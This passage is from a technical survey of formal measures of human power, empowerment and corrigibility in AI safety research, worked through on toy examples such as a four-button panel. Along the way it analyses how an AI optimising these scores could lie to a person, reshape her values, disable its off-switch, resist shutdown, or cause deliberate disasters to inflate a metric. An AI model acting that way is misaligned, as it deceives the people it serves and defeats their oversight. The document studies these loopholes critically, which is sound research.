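A person can have high capacity and still be unable to attain any of her goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to act. She also has a board with seven switches that are irrelevant to her goals. The robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches.

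If the switches work, she can flip any one of seven, or none, at each of three steps. That gives $8^3 = 512$ distinguishable sequences, so her empowerment is 9 bits. If the rooms are open, she can enter one of four rooms at any of the three steps, or never enter one. That gives $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ possibilities, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the switches and leave her unable to achieve any of her goals.

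| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Capability for each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms blocked | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With $m$ switches, $N$ rooms and $T$ steps, the two capacities are $T\log_2(m+1)$ and $\log_2(NT+1)$. The first is larger whenever there are more switches than rooms, and the gap has no upper limit. A designer could avoid the problem by leaving the switches out of the description of an outcome, as Klyubin and colleagues left a box out of the agent's sensor, but would first have to know that nobody cares about the switches.

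Individual power requires the same knowledge, as a list of goals. If the list contains only the four rooms, the measure favours opening them. Heitzig and Potham worry that a list could be distorted or manipulated, for example by including many more versions of one goal than of others. Suppose the list for the four-button panel contained ten slightly different goals that outcome B would satisfy, and one each for A, C and D. Her score would be $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits before the link was cut and $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits after, so the cut would lower it by only 0.38 bits instead of 2.

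One remedy they discuss is to make every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. On the toggle board, this would lead the robot to choose the switches again. In three steps, she can reach 64 arrangements of the switches, counting the one she starts with, which gives 6 bits if we ignore discounting. With the rooms open, she can reach only the four rooms or stay where she is, which gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits.

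### A scrambled interface

Goal revelation does not guarantee attainment either. In another example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an interface offers a person two goals. It delivers the one she pursues 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. An observer therefore learns her goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface instead delivers the other goal whenever it does not fail, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much, and goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. But her capability for each goal falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor, computed with $\zeta = 1$, falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

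The same holds for any number of goals and any rearrangement of them, as long as the prior is uniform. This extends Reddy and colleagues' observation about shuffled keys to goals. The proof uses only which goals lead to which events, so a lie can have the same effect as rewiring. Suppose the assistant convinces the person at the four-button panel that each button leads to the next button's outcome, with D leading to A's. She then presses the wrong button for every goal and never gets what she wants. Capacity and goal revelation are still 2 bits, and effective empowerment is still 1.357. Individual power falls to minus infinity, because it is the logarithm of a quantity that is now zero.

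Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measures of attainment guarantee anything about the power a person retains. An assistant that maximised goal revelation would have no reason to prefer a working interface to one that always delivers the wrong thing.

### How often the measures agree

These examples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in random situations. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. Each state was a random table of eight actions and five outcomes, and the outcomes were the goals. The simulated person always chose the action most likely to attain her goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states.

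Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Most of the uncertainty about her goal remained because the outcomes were noisy. Aliasing, which occurred in states where the same action was best for two goals, accounted for only 0.138 of the 2.32 bits.

The measures often gave different states in an environment the highest score. Capacity and goal revelation had the same top state 57.8% of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did 41.8% of the time. The differences were usually small, since the state with the highest floor ranked on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. The floor rises with individual power, so the two rank these states in the same order.

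The simulation's design made the measures more likely to agree. Every outcome was a goal, so no action was useless in the way the switches were, and nothing scrambled the link between the simulated person's goals and what she attained. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that either useless actions or a scrambled link can eliminate the agreement entirely. The simulated person was also perfectly rational, so the simulation contained no link cuts. It shows how far the measures differ without steering.

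### Using the results

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. They note that a robot that maximises individual power could also tamper with the list of goals it uses. Their guarantees apply to the robot's model of the person, and to the real person only as far as that model is accurate.

They propose a second floor for monitoring systems in use, which does not require a model of what she would do for other goals. It needs two figures from records of past interactions. One is the *hit rate* $p$, the share of occasions on which she attained the goal she was pursuing. The other is the *chance rate* $q$, the probability that what happened would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. With a uniform prior, goal revelation is at least

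$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

On the four-button panel, each outcome satisfies one goal in four, so the chance rate is 25%. The hit rate is 100% before any intervention, which gives a floor of 2 bits. After a link cut, a group of people whose goals are evenly spread would get what they want only at the chance rate, so the floor would be zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the figure only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

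Somebody also has to record which goal each person was pursuing. If people state their goals after talking to the assistant, the hit rate stays at 100% even when their goals have changed. If they state them beforehand, the hit rate measures how often the outcome matches what they originally wanted, but it would also count cases where someone changed their mind for good reasons as failures.

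## Turner et al.: attainable utility and best play

Heitzig and Potham call their capability measure a hybrid of attainable utility and reachability, two quantities developed to stop AI systems from causing side effects. Both measure what an agent could achieve under best play, meaning it always does whatever is best for the goal in question. On the four-button panel, this assumption determines whether such a measure changes when the link is cut.

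### Three measures that contain a maximum

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) address the problem that designers often specify the wrong reward function. If a factory robot breaks a machine because of a badly chosen reward, correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the machine. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. The correct reward function need not be in the set. They expect that an action that leaves many arbitrary goals as attainable as before will usually do the same for the correct one.

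Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the discounted reward that the robot would collect under the auxiliary function $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and acted optimally for $R_i$ from then on:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a')\right].$$

The penalty compares the action with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

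The robot then receives its task reward $R$ minus a scaled penalty,

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)},$$

where the designer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed, asks which states an agent can still get to. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

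$$\text{Reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Without discounting, this is the highest probability with which any policy ever gets there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Gains in reachability don't count. Breaking a hundred vases costs more than breaking one, because it puts more states out of reach.

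Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's *POWER* as its average optimal value over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right], \qquad V^*_R(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi_R(s).$$

Turner et al. subtract $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control the state it is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down, but they caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally.

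POWER avoids some faults of $n$-step empowerment, which depends only on the state after a fixed number of steps. Turner and colleagues give an example of two situations that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose an intermediate state and a later state independently in only one of them. POWER is higher in that situation for most distributions of reward. They suggest that one could repair empowerment by measuring the capacity from actions to the whole series of states. The repaired formula would still contain a maximum, as POWER does.

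### Best play at the panel

We can apply these measures to the person at the panel instead of an AI. We use four reward functions, each worth 1 for one outcome and 0 for the others. Before any intervention, she can reach any of the four outcomes under best play, so her average attainable utility is 1. After the option removal, she can reach only A or B, so the average falls to 0.5. Her average loss of reachability over the four outcomes is also 0.5.

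Neither form of steering changes these figures, for the same reason that neither changes capacity. Here there is one maximum for each reward function, and steering changes none of these maxima, so it cannot change their average.

For a second comparison, suppose each outcome's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. If outcomes are permanent once reached, POWER is the average value of the best reachable outcome. The highest of $k$ such values averages $k/(k+1)$, so POWER is 0.8 with four reachable outcomes and about 0.67 with two.

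Turner and colleagues acknowledge that best play can exaggerate what an agent can do. Some policy would have you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with a function, *pol*, which takes a reward function and returns the policy the agent would actually use. This is a goal-conditioned policy, though they don't call it that. They illustrate it with an agent facing an enormous number of actions, only two of which lead to two of the five final states. With uniformly distributed rewards, the agent scores 0.5 if it acts at random, 0.75 once it can reach the other three states, and 0.83 once it can reach all five.

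The table shows the effect of the same replacement on the panel. For the random rewards, we assume she normally presses the button labeled with the outcome she values most.

| | One goal at a time, best play | One goal at a time, her own policy | Random rewards, best play | Random rewards, her own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Goal change | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Link cut | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
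| Option removal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

After the link cut she attains only B, one of the four goals. With random rewards she gets an average outcome instead of her favourite. Her own policy also lowers the last figure in the option-removal row, because she wastes some presses. Half the time her favourite is C or D, and she gets A, which is worth 0.4 on average when it isn't her favourite. Under best play, she would choose whichever of A and B she preferred.

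These averages are the same for someone who always presses B and someone who presses at random, since both attain each goal a quarter of the time on average. Their individual power differs because it squares each capability before adding them up. The goal change affects neither individual power nor any of the four columns.

### An AI that preserves its own abilities

The original proposals preserve the AI's abilities. Heitzig and Potham object that both attainable utility preservation and relative reachability quantify what the AI's actions rule out but do not measure human capability. The person is part of the AI's environment, and the maximum is taken over the AI's policies instead of hers. The penalty can therefore respond to steering if steering changes what the AI could bring about.

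Suppose the assistant's auxiliary reward functions are the four goals on the panel, and it can affect the outcome only through her. At first she ignores what it says. If it does nothing, it can expect outcome A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. It has a single chance to make her obedient, after which it could name any button and she would press it. Every attainable utility would then be 1. If we ignore discounting, the penalty for making her obedient is

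$$|1-0.7| + 3 \times |1-0.1| = 3.$$

The attainable utilities after doing nothing sum to 1, so the scaled penalty is also 3. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty lowers the reward by 2.01, about twice what their agents received for completing a task.

Relative reachability would not penalise this, because the assistant's abilities have only increased. Turner and colleagues penalise increases as well as decreases because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from operators it expects to shut it down. Hiding would preserve the agent's ability to pursue nearly every goal.

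Now suppose that she is obedient from the start. The assistant can speak to her twice before she presses a button, and she follows its most recent instruction, or her own wishes if it has given none. It first tells her to press B and then stays silent. At the first step, the penalty is zero because all four attainable utilities are 1 whether it speaks or not, since its second message could still send her to any button. At the second step, it does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty. The assistant has therefore made her press B regardless of what she wants, without incurring any penalty.

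Turner and colleagues identified the same gap in an off-switch example. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, the formula compares this with waiting and disabling it at the second, so the penalty is only 1. Comparing it with being shut down would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 for their default discount factor of 0.996.

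The table shows the scaled penalty for each intervention on the panel. In the middle column, the assistant acts just before she presses and has no further influence. In the right column, it can still redirect her afterwards but cannot restore the wiring.

| | Last chance to act | Can still redirect her |
|---|---|---|
| Goal change | 1.2 | 0 |
| Link cut | 1.8 | 0 |
| Option removal | 0.4 | 0.5 |

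When the assistant has no further influence, the penalty registers the goal change, which the other scores on the panel did not. Outcome A becomes less likely by 0.6 and outcome B more likely by 0.6, and the penalty adds these changes to get 1.2. But it would penalize good advice just as much. If an electrician had swapped the wires behind A and B and the assistant told the human, the probabilities would shift by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and the penalty would again be 1.2.

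If the assistant can still redirect her, the penalty, like capacity, responds to lost options but not to steering, because the assistant's optimum already includes everything it could persuade her to do. The penalty therefore gives the least protection to the people over whom an assistant has the most influence. It may discourage the assistant from acquiring that influence, as in the first example, but only once. The assistant still gains from acquiring it if her obedience is worth more than 2.01 units of reward over the following months.

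Turner and colleagues address this by imagining the action followed by several steps of inaction, and comparing the result with inaction throughout. On the panel, the instruction followed by silence leads to B, while silence alone leads to her own choice. The four differences are 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the penalty before scaling is 1.8 instead of zero. But they compare only what the agent could attain at the end of the imagined period. If she presses a button every day and each outcome lasts one day, the effect of today's instruction may be gone by then, and the penalty is zero again. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two imagined futures at every step, which would include the day she got the wrong outcome.

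The choice of baseline also matters when people act for themselves. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent that must preserve the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, since eating it can't be undone. At the panel, the same agent might try to stop her from pressing any button, because a press settles the outcome. Comparing each of the agent's actions with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, since she would have pressed a button anyway.

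In Turner and colleagues' experiments, the version with imagined inaction used 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions and avoided the unwanted behaviour in all five small grid worlds. The simpler version, which looked only one step ahead, disabled its off-switch. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports similar caution in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation where simple rules update a grid of cells. The five grid worlds included people the agent could bump into or block but not talk to. The results are therefore good evidence that the method reduces physical side effects, but the experiments did not test persuasion.

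### Non-obstruction

Turner moved from the AI's abilities to the person's with *non-obstruction*, a criterion he proposed in 2020. His motive was corrigibility, roughly the property that an AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on leaves the person at least as well off, for every goal in some set, as leaving it off:

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on}) \ge V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in the set.}$$

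Here $V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}$ is how well she would do at goal $P$ if she pursued it in her own way. One can allow small losses, since almost any change in the world makes some goal slightly harder.

The link cut fails this test, because she would do worse if she wanted A, C or D. The option removal fails it for C and D. If we replaced *pol* with best play, the link cut would pass, since an ideal player would ignore the instruction.

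Non-obstruction checks each goal separately, so a gain for one goal cannot make up for a loss on another. The error-prone person pressed the right button 47.5% of the time, and an assistant that made her press B every time slightly raised her individual power. By Turner's criterion, that assistant obstructed her, because her chance of attaining each of A, C and D fell from 47.5% to zero. The drawback of this strictness is that an assistant that greatly improved her chances for three goals would still fail if it noticeably reduced them for the fourth.

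The comparison with the AI switched off can also allow bad behaviour. If a salesman would otherwise have talked the human into pressing B regardless of what she wanted, an assistant that does the same leaves her no worse off for any goal, so it passes the test.

Whether the goal change fails depends on when we read off her goal. If $P$ is what she wants as she presses, she attains every goal with the assistant on or off, so the goal change passes. Turner's own example suggests reading her goal earlier. He imagines asking an AI to help him buy shoes and ending up with blue ones whatever he originally wanted, and he counts this as obstruction. On the panel, an assistant could produce the goal change by making six out of every seven people who arrive wanting A want B instead. Someone who arrived wanting A would then get it one time in seven instead of always, so judged by her original goal,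 the assistant has obstructed her.

This reading requires *pol* to include how she would respond to persuasion under goals she may never have held. Turner doubts that anyone could write such a function down, and offers non-obstruction as a tool for analysis rather than a design for an AI. The reading would also count against a teacher whose honest encouragement gave a student a new ambition, if the student then did worse by the standard of the old one.

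## Harms and Turner: two measures of corrigibility

Turner used non-obstruction to explain why corrigibility is worth having. He also tried to measure part of corrigibility directly, as how much a person can change the rules an AI follows. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later measured how far a person's values shape the world through her actions. Harms calls the person an AI serves, and who may correct it, its *principal*.

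### A channel from her policy to the AI's

In Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), a human and an AI each follow a policy, a rule that says what to do in every situation. Their actions can change each other's policies, as when she types a new program into the AI's terminal. Turner defines *policy-modification corrigibility* as a channel capacity:

$$\max_{p(\Pi^H)} I\left(\pi^H_t;\, \pi^{AI}_n \mid s_t, \pi^{AI}_t\right).$$

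Here $\pi^H_t$ is her policy now and $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the AI's policy at some later time $n$. The maximum is over all distributions on $\Pi^H$, the set of policies "cognitively accessible" to her, roughly those she can think up and follow. An AI that jumps left whenever she jumps left doesn't score well for that, because its policy of copying her never changes. The score is zero if the AI kills her or disables the terminal before she can reprogram it. If she can change only one bit of the program per turn, the score starts small and grows as she gets more turns.

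To apply this to the panel, suppose the four buttons install four different programs in the assistant. A policy specifies which button she presses in response to what she hears. If the assistant either stays silent or tells her to press B, each policy assigns one button to silence and one to the instruction, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 policies.

If all sixteen policies are accessible, the capacity is 2 bits whether or not the assistant speaks, since under some of them she ignores the instruction. If she can't help obeying, only the four policies under which she presses B on request are accessible. The capacity is then still 2 bits if the assistant stays silent, but zero if it tells her to press B. A maximum over presses would be 2 bits in both cases. Turner takes the maximum over policies, which includes her reactions in the channel, so the score can register a link cut that she can't resist.

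The measure still doesn't depend on which policy she follows. If we add one accessible policy that presses A on hearing the instruction, the capacity rises from zero to 1 bit, even if she would never follow that policy. The goal change leaves the score at 2 bits because it changes only which of the accessible policies she follows. The option removal lowers the score to 1 bit.

### What counts as manipulation

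Turner illustrates the measure with a person and an AI choosing whether to paint a room red or blue. She can attempt a colour, insist on one, or reprogram the AI. The AI can persuade her, which overrides an attempt but not insistence. If it manipulates her, it gets its colour with some probability whatever she does, and trying to reprogram it has no effect. It can also force a colour outright.

Manipulation lowers the score, and stronger manipulation lowers it further. Persuasion doesn't, because Turner presumes that the human has accessible policies that ignore persuasion. In the panel example, suppose the assistant starts with a fifth program and manipulates her so that, half the time, the assistant keeps this program whichever button she presses. The capacity is then 1 bit instead of 2. If manipulation succeeds with probability $x$, the capacity is $2(1-x)$ bits.

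This separates influence she could resist from influence she couldn't. That is a reasonable distinction for hypnosis or threats of violence, but it permits a great deal of dishonest influence. If she could see through a lie by checking it, she has an accessible policy of checking, and the lie doesn't affect the score even if she never checks. Turner describes non-manipulative persuasion more strictly, as offering true considerations without filtering them, but the formula doesn't test for truth.

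One commenter on the post pointed out that Turner's example writes manipulation into the rules of the game. In a real application, someone would have to define manipulation first, and the AI could freely use any form the definition left out. The forum user tailcalled objected in comments on *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* that the maximum can depend on policies no human would adopt. For example, an AI that accepted any correction from people who first entered its torture chamber would score very well. Turner replied that he was offering an interesting quantity, not a solution, and edited the post to make this clear.

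Another commenter objected that the measure counts changes regardless of whether anyone wants them. If there are $10^{30}$ good AI policies and $10^{50}$ bad ones, an AI that let us install any of the good ones would score $\log_2 10^{30} \approx 100$ bits, while one that let us install only the bad ones would score about 166. The commenter suggested weighting the changes by how much people care about them, and replacing the sharp boundary around accessible policies with a measure of how hard each one is to find and adopt. The score would then reflect manipulation that makes a good policy harder, but not impossible, to think of.

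Turner had listed several gaps himself. The AI could do the opposite of whatever the human specifies, which conveys just as much information. It could accept her correction, then kill her just before putting it into effect. It could also steer her into changing only its behavior in situations that never arise, although this stops working if she can install every possible policy. He concluded that the measure captures part of corrigibility but is "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against".

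### Harms's measure of power

Harms published his measure in 2024 as part of a proposal to build AI systems whose only goal is to be corrigible. He says that a person has power over some part of the world if her values shape it by way of her actions. His test compares two cases. In one, her action follows from her values, and in the other it follows from values drawn at random. The more the first case is better by her own lights, the more power she has:

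$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}\big[v(d)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[v(d')\big],$$

$$a \sim P(a \mid v), \quad d \sim P(d \mid v', a), \qquad a' \sim P(a \mid v'), \quad d' \sim P(d \mid v', a').$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values, drawn independently from a fixed distribution $Q$, and $v(d)$ is how good outcome $d$ is according to $v$. She takes action $a$ in the first case and $a'$ in the second. The probabilities $P$ come from a model of how she acts and how the world responds. If we fix $v$ and average only over $v'$, we get what Harms calls *local power*.

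The first outcome, $d$, depends on her action and on $v'$, but not directly on $v$. Harms did this because people reveal their values in ways other than by acting on them. His earlier attempt compared her action with doing nothing. Under that formula, an AI could have read her body language, waited for her to do anything at all, and then rearranged the world to suit her. The formula would have counted this as her having power, even though which action she took made no difference.

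His main example is a queen called Alice, whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.15 = 0.645,$$

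and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The average value of her meals is 44.5. If random values had determined her order, each dish would have been equally likely, with an average value of $(80 + 10 - 50)/3 \approx 13.3$. The difference, about 31.2, is her local power.

| What the servants do | Average value of her meals | Her local power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she ordered 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 |
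| Always bring what she ordered | 70 | 56.7 |
| Read her body language and bring her favourite, whatever she ordered | 80 | 0 |
| Make her order pizza, whatever she wants, and bring it | 80 | 0 |

Reliable servants raise her power to 56.7. The mind-reading servants feed her best, but her orders make no difference, so the two halves of the formula are equal and her power is zero. In this respect the measure is stricter than individual power, which is high if she gets what she would want, whether or not her own action caused it.

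The last row adapts Harms's answer to a reader who asked whether the AI would push its principal into asking for whatever is easiest to provide. Harms replied that if Alice says "Pizza, please!" regardless of her values, the result is pizza in both halves of the formula, and subtracting one from the other leaves zero. This is true even though pizza is Alice's favourite.

### The four-button test

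For the panel, suppose each possible set of values assigns 1 to one of the four outcomes and 0 to the others, and $Q$ makes all four sets equally likely. The second half of the formula is then always 1/4, because independently drawn values have a 1/4 chance of assigning 1 to whichever outcome occurs. The first half is her average chance of getting the outcome she values if she acts on those values.

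| | Average chance of attaining a goal | Power | How often she gets what she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 0.75 | always |
| Goal change | 1 | 0.75 | always |
| Link cut | 0.25 | 0 | 10% of the time |
| Option removal | 0.5 | 0.25 | 80% of the time |

On this panel, Harms's power equals the average attainable utility under the human's own policy, minus a quarter. It therefore ranks the interventions in the same order as that average, and it also depends on a good model of the human.

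Harms's measure also handles an error-prone person better than individual power does. The Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ presses the right button 47.5% of the time, so her power under this measure is 0.475 − 0.25 = 0.225. Getting her to press B every time lowers it to zero, although it raised her individual power. Removing two of her options lowers it to about 0.12, although this too would raise her individual power. The results differ because Harms averages the chances without squaring them, which gives no extra weight to reliability.

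Power can also be negative. If the assistant convinces an accurate person that each button leads to the next button's outcome, she never gets what she wants, and her power is −0.25. She would do better by pressing at random, which gives a power of zero.

### Why the measure ignores what she really wants

The score falls if the assistant forces her press, but not if it reshapes her values. The formula draws $v$ and $v'$ from $Q$, which stays the same however much the assistant changes her mind. Harms warns that an AI maximising her power would have no aversion to brainwashing her, and would do it whenever that increased her power in some other way.

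Suppose the person at the panel slips and presses the wrong button one time in ten, which gives her a power of 0.65. The assistant can give her training that makes her perfectly accurate but also makes her want B. Her power then rises to 0.75. The formula does not lower this score for the change in what she wants, so Harms multiplies the gain in power by a penalty for changed values.

An obvious alternative is to replace $Q$ with the probabilities of what she actually wants. Harms rejects this because it would reward the AI for making her values more random. On the working panel, her press always gets her what she wants, so the first half of the formula is 1. The second half becomes the chance that two independent draws from her real wants agree, which gives

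$$1 - (0.7^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2) = 0.48.$$

If the assistant got her to want all four outcomes equally, her power would rise to 0.75. If she decided she wanted only A, it would fall to zero, because her values could not then have been different. Effective empowerment has the same fault, and neither score shows that her goals changed.

Fixing the distribution in advance removes this incentive, and Harms notes that many fixed distributions would work. He can't give every possible set of values the same probability, because there are infinitely many, so he makes simpler values more probable, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. This choice affects what the AI prepares for, because the formula gives full weight to simple values even if the principal has never held them and never will.

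### Several choices in a row

The measure so far covers a single action by the principal. Harms extends it to a longer period by averaging it over every time step, then argues that the result isn't corrigible. An AI told to turn everything into paperclips would still give weight to that command after the principal had changed her mind. It might also refuse to shut down when told to, because shutting down would deprive her later selves of a powerful and obedient agent.

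Averaging also gives the AI a reason to steer her when she chooses between the two doors. Take the nine places behind the exits as her possible goals, each worth 1 if she reaches it. Her power is zero in the room with one exit, where her choices change nothing, and 8/9 − 1/9 ≈ 0.78 in the room with eight exits, behind door 2. If she chooses door 2 one time in five, her expected power in the next room is about 0.16. Her power in the hall is only 1/9, because the formula counts what her choice of door achieves by itself and leaves the later choice of exit to the random values. Her total power over the two steps is about 0.27.

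If the AI persuades her to take door 2 regardless of what she wants, her power in the hall falls to zero, but her power in the next room is certain to be 0.78, so the total nearly triples. Multiplying by a penalty for changed values doesn't help, because the AI has not changed her values.

Harms suggests putting most of the weight on the present moment, using the AI's best guess of what time it is. If only the current choice counted, the AI would have no reason to talk her out of door 1. But such an agent would care little about her future power, and Harms thinks some smoothing over nearby moments might work better. He leaves the details open.

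### The minus sign

In 2025, Harms published *Serious Flaws in CAST*, about his own proposal, "corrigibility as singular target". The worst flaw is in the definition of power. The formula subtracts its second half, which describes the normal situation, in which the principal's action follows from her values. An AI can therefore raise the score by making that situation very bad.

In the panel's example, the assistant controls the outcome, sees which button she presses, and knows what she wants. It can cause a disaster that is worth $-t$ to her whatever her values are. Its rule is to deliver the outcome she pressed for if her press doesn't match what she wants, and to cause the disaster if it does.

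In the first half of the formula, her press follows from $v$, while the wants that the assistant can observe are $v'$. These differ three times in four, and she then gets what $v$ favours. The first half is therefore $0.75 - 0.25t$. In the second half, the press and the wants both come from $v'$, so they always match, the disaster always happens, and the value is $-t$. Her power is

$$(0.75 - 0.25t) - (-t) = 0.75\,(1+t).$$

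An obedient assistant scores only 0.75, so an assistant that causes any disaster scores higher, and a worse disaster raises the score further. The higher score comes from hypothetical cases in which the button the human presses doesn't match what she wants. In practice she always presses the button for what she wants, and the assistant causes the disaster every time.

Harms found the problem while working through a toy example a reader had asked about. No other researcher who had read his work seemed to have noticed it, though he adds that few had examined the mathematics closely. He had warned from the start that the formula was surely wrong. The warning mattered because others might want to train on such a formula. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, a research proposal by Potham and Harms (2025), lists reinforcement learning with a formal corrigibility score among several ways to train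 a corrigible model. In 2024, Harms had preferred to train on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, because he trusted people to spot a subtle failure in a concrete case more than he trusted any equation.

Harms considers two repairs. One is to drop the second half and maximise $\mathbb{E}[v(d)]$. On the panel this adds 0.25 to every score, so the interventions stay in the same order, and the disaster now counts against the assistant. Servants who read Alice's body language would still get no credit for it, because in the formula they read $v'$. Harms worries about ambiguous orders. If the principal's words leave several readings open, the AI does best by serving whatever most simple values have in common, and most of them might favour an AI that gathers resources and influence. The AI could then start gathering them before the principal had made herself clear.

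The other repair keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, so that her press and her observable wants are independent in both halves. On the panel this removes the reward for the disaster. The rule above now scores 0.5625 for every $t$, less than the 0.75 for obedience. But it leaves a different weakness, which Harms had already noticed in 2024. The AI can also raise the score by making the world worse for people whose orders it isn't following. Suppose that the assistant always obeys, but arranges for each outcome to be worth −1 instead of 0 to anyone who didn't want it. She gets nothing better than before, yet her power doubles to 1.5:

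$$1 - \left(\tfrac14 \times 1 - \tfrac34 \times 1\right) = 1.5.$$

The third set of values is meant to teach the AI to ignore whatever it can tell about what she wants. Harms explains that a designer couldn't just assume the AI can't tell, because if that assumption were wrong, nobody could know what the AI would do. He is not satisfied with the repair, which complicates the formula and keeps the minus sign, and he recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

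The remaining flaws concern the proposal as a whole. Harms had hoped that a nearly corrigible AI would help people find its faults and so become more corrigible, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a basin. He now points out that two systems may behave almost alike but work very differently inside. For example, if no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, the last improvement would require a new kind of system, and a change that large could just as easily make things worse.

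Harms has also become less confident that testing will reveal what needs fixing. An engineer who silences a grinding engine can drive the car to check whether the fault is gone. With a very capable AI, the equivalent test might cause an irreversible catastrophe, so developers have to rely on warning signs they can observe beforehand. Harms expects these signs to disappear quickly as developers train them away, long before the AI is reliably corrigible. He still considers corrigibility a better target than human values in general, but thinks developers would need a much better theory of how minds work to know which signs to watch.

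## Comparing her choice with the one she would have made alone

Most of the measures so far, including Harms's power, do not register the goal change because they never compare what the person chooses with what she would otherwise have chosen. A measure can make that comparison directly by using what she would have done if the assistant had done nothing as the baseline.

### The distance between two sets of presses

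Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that she presses button $x$ if the assistant does nothing, and $p(x)$ the probability after it acts. The *total variation distance* between the two is

$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - p_0(x)|.$$

The distance is 0 if she presses every button as often as before and 1 if she presses only buttons she would never have pressed. The goal change makes A less likely by 0.6 and B more likely by 0.6, so the distance is 0.6. The link cut makes B more likely by 0.9 and the other three buttons less likely by a total of 0.9, so the distance is 0.9. The option removal changes only the wiring, so the distance is 0 if she doesn't adapt to it.

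| | Distance from baseline | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 2 bits |
| Goal change | 0.6 | 2 bits |
| Link cut | 0.9 | 2 bits |
| Option removal | 0 | 1 bit |

On this panel, the distance and capacity each detect only the changes that the other misses. If she did adapt to the option removal by pressing A whenever she wanted C or D, the distance would be 0.2. Comparing outcomes instead of presses would also give 0.2, because outcome A becomes more frequent. But removing an option she never used would still give 0.

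The distance measures how much her choices changed, but not whether the change was good for her. Suppose an electrician swapped the wires behind A and B, and the assistant tells her so. She then presses B when she wants A and A when she wants B, and the distance is 0.6. If the wires are in order and the assistant falsely says they were swapped, her presses change in the same way, so the distance is still 0.6. The warning raises her chance of getting what she wants from 20% to 100%, and the lie lowers it from 100% to 20%. An assistant that had to keep the distance small would have as much reason to withhold the warning as the lie.

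### Harms's similarity factor

Harms compares her values instead of her presses. His score for an AI's policy $\pi$ is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{power} \mid \pi] - \mathbb{E}[\text{power} \mid \pi_0]\big) \times \text{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

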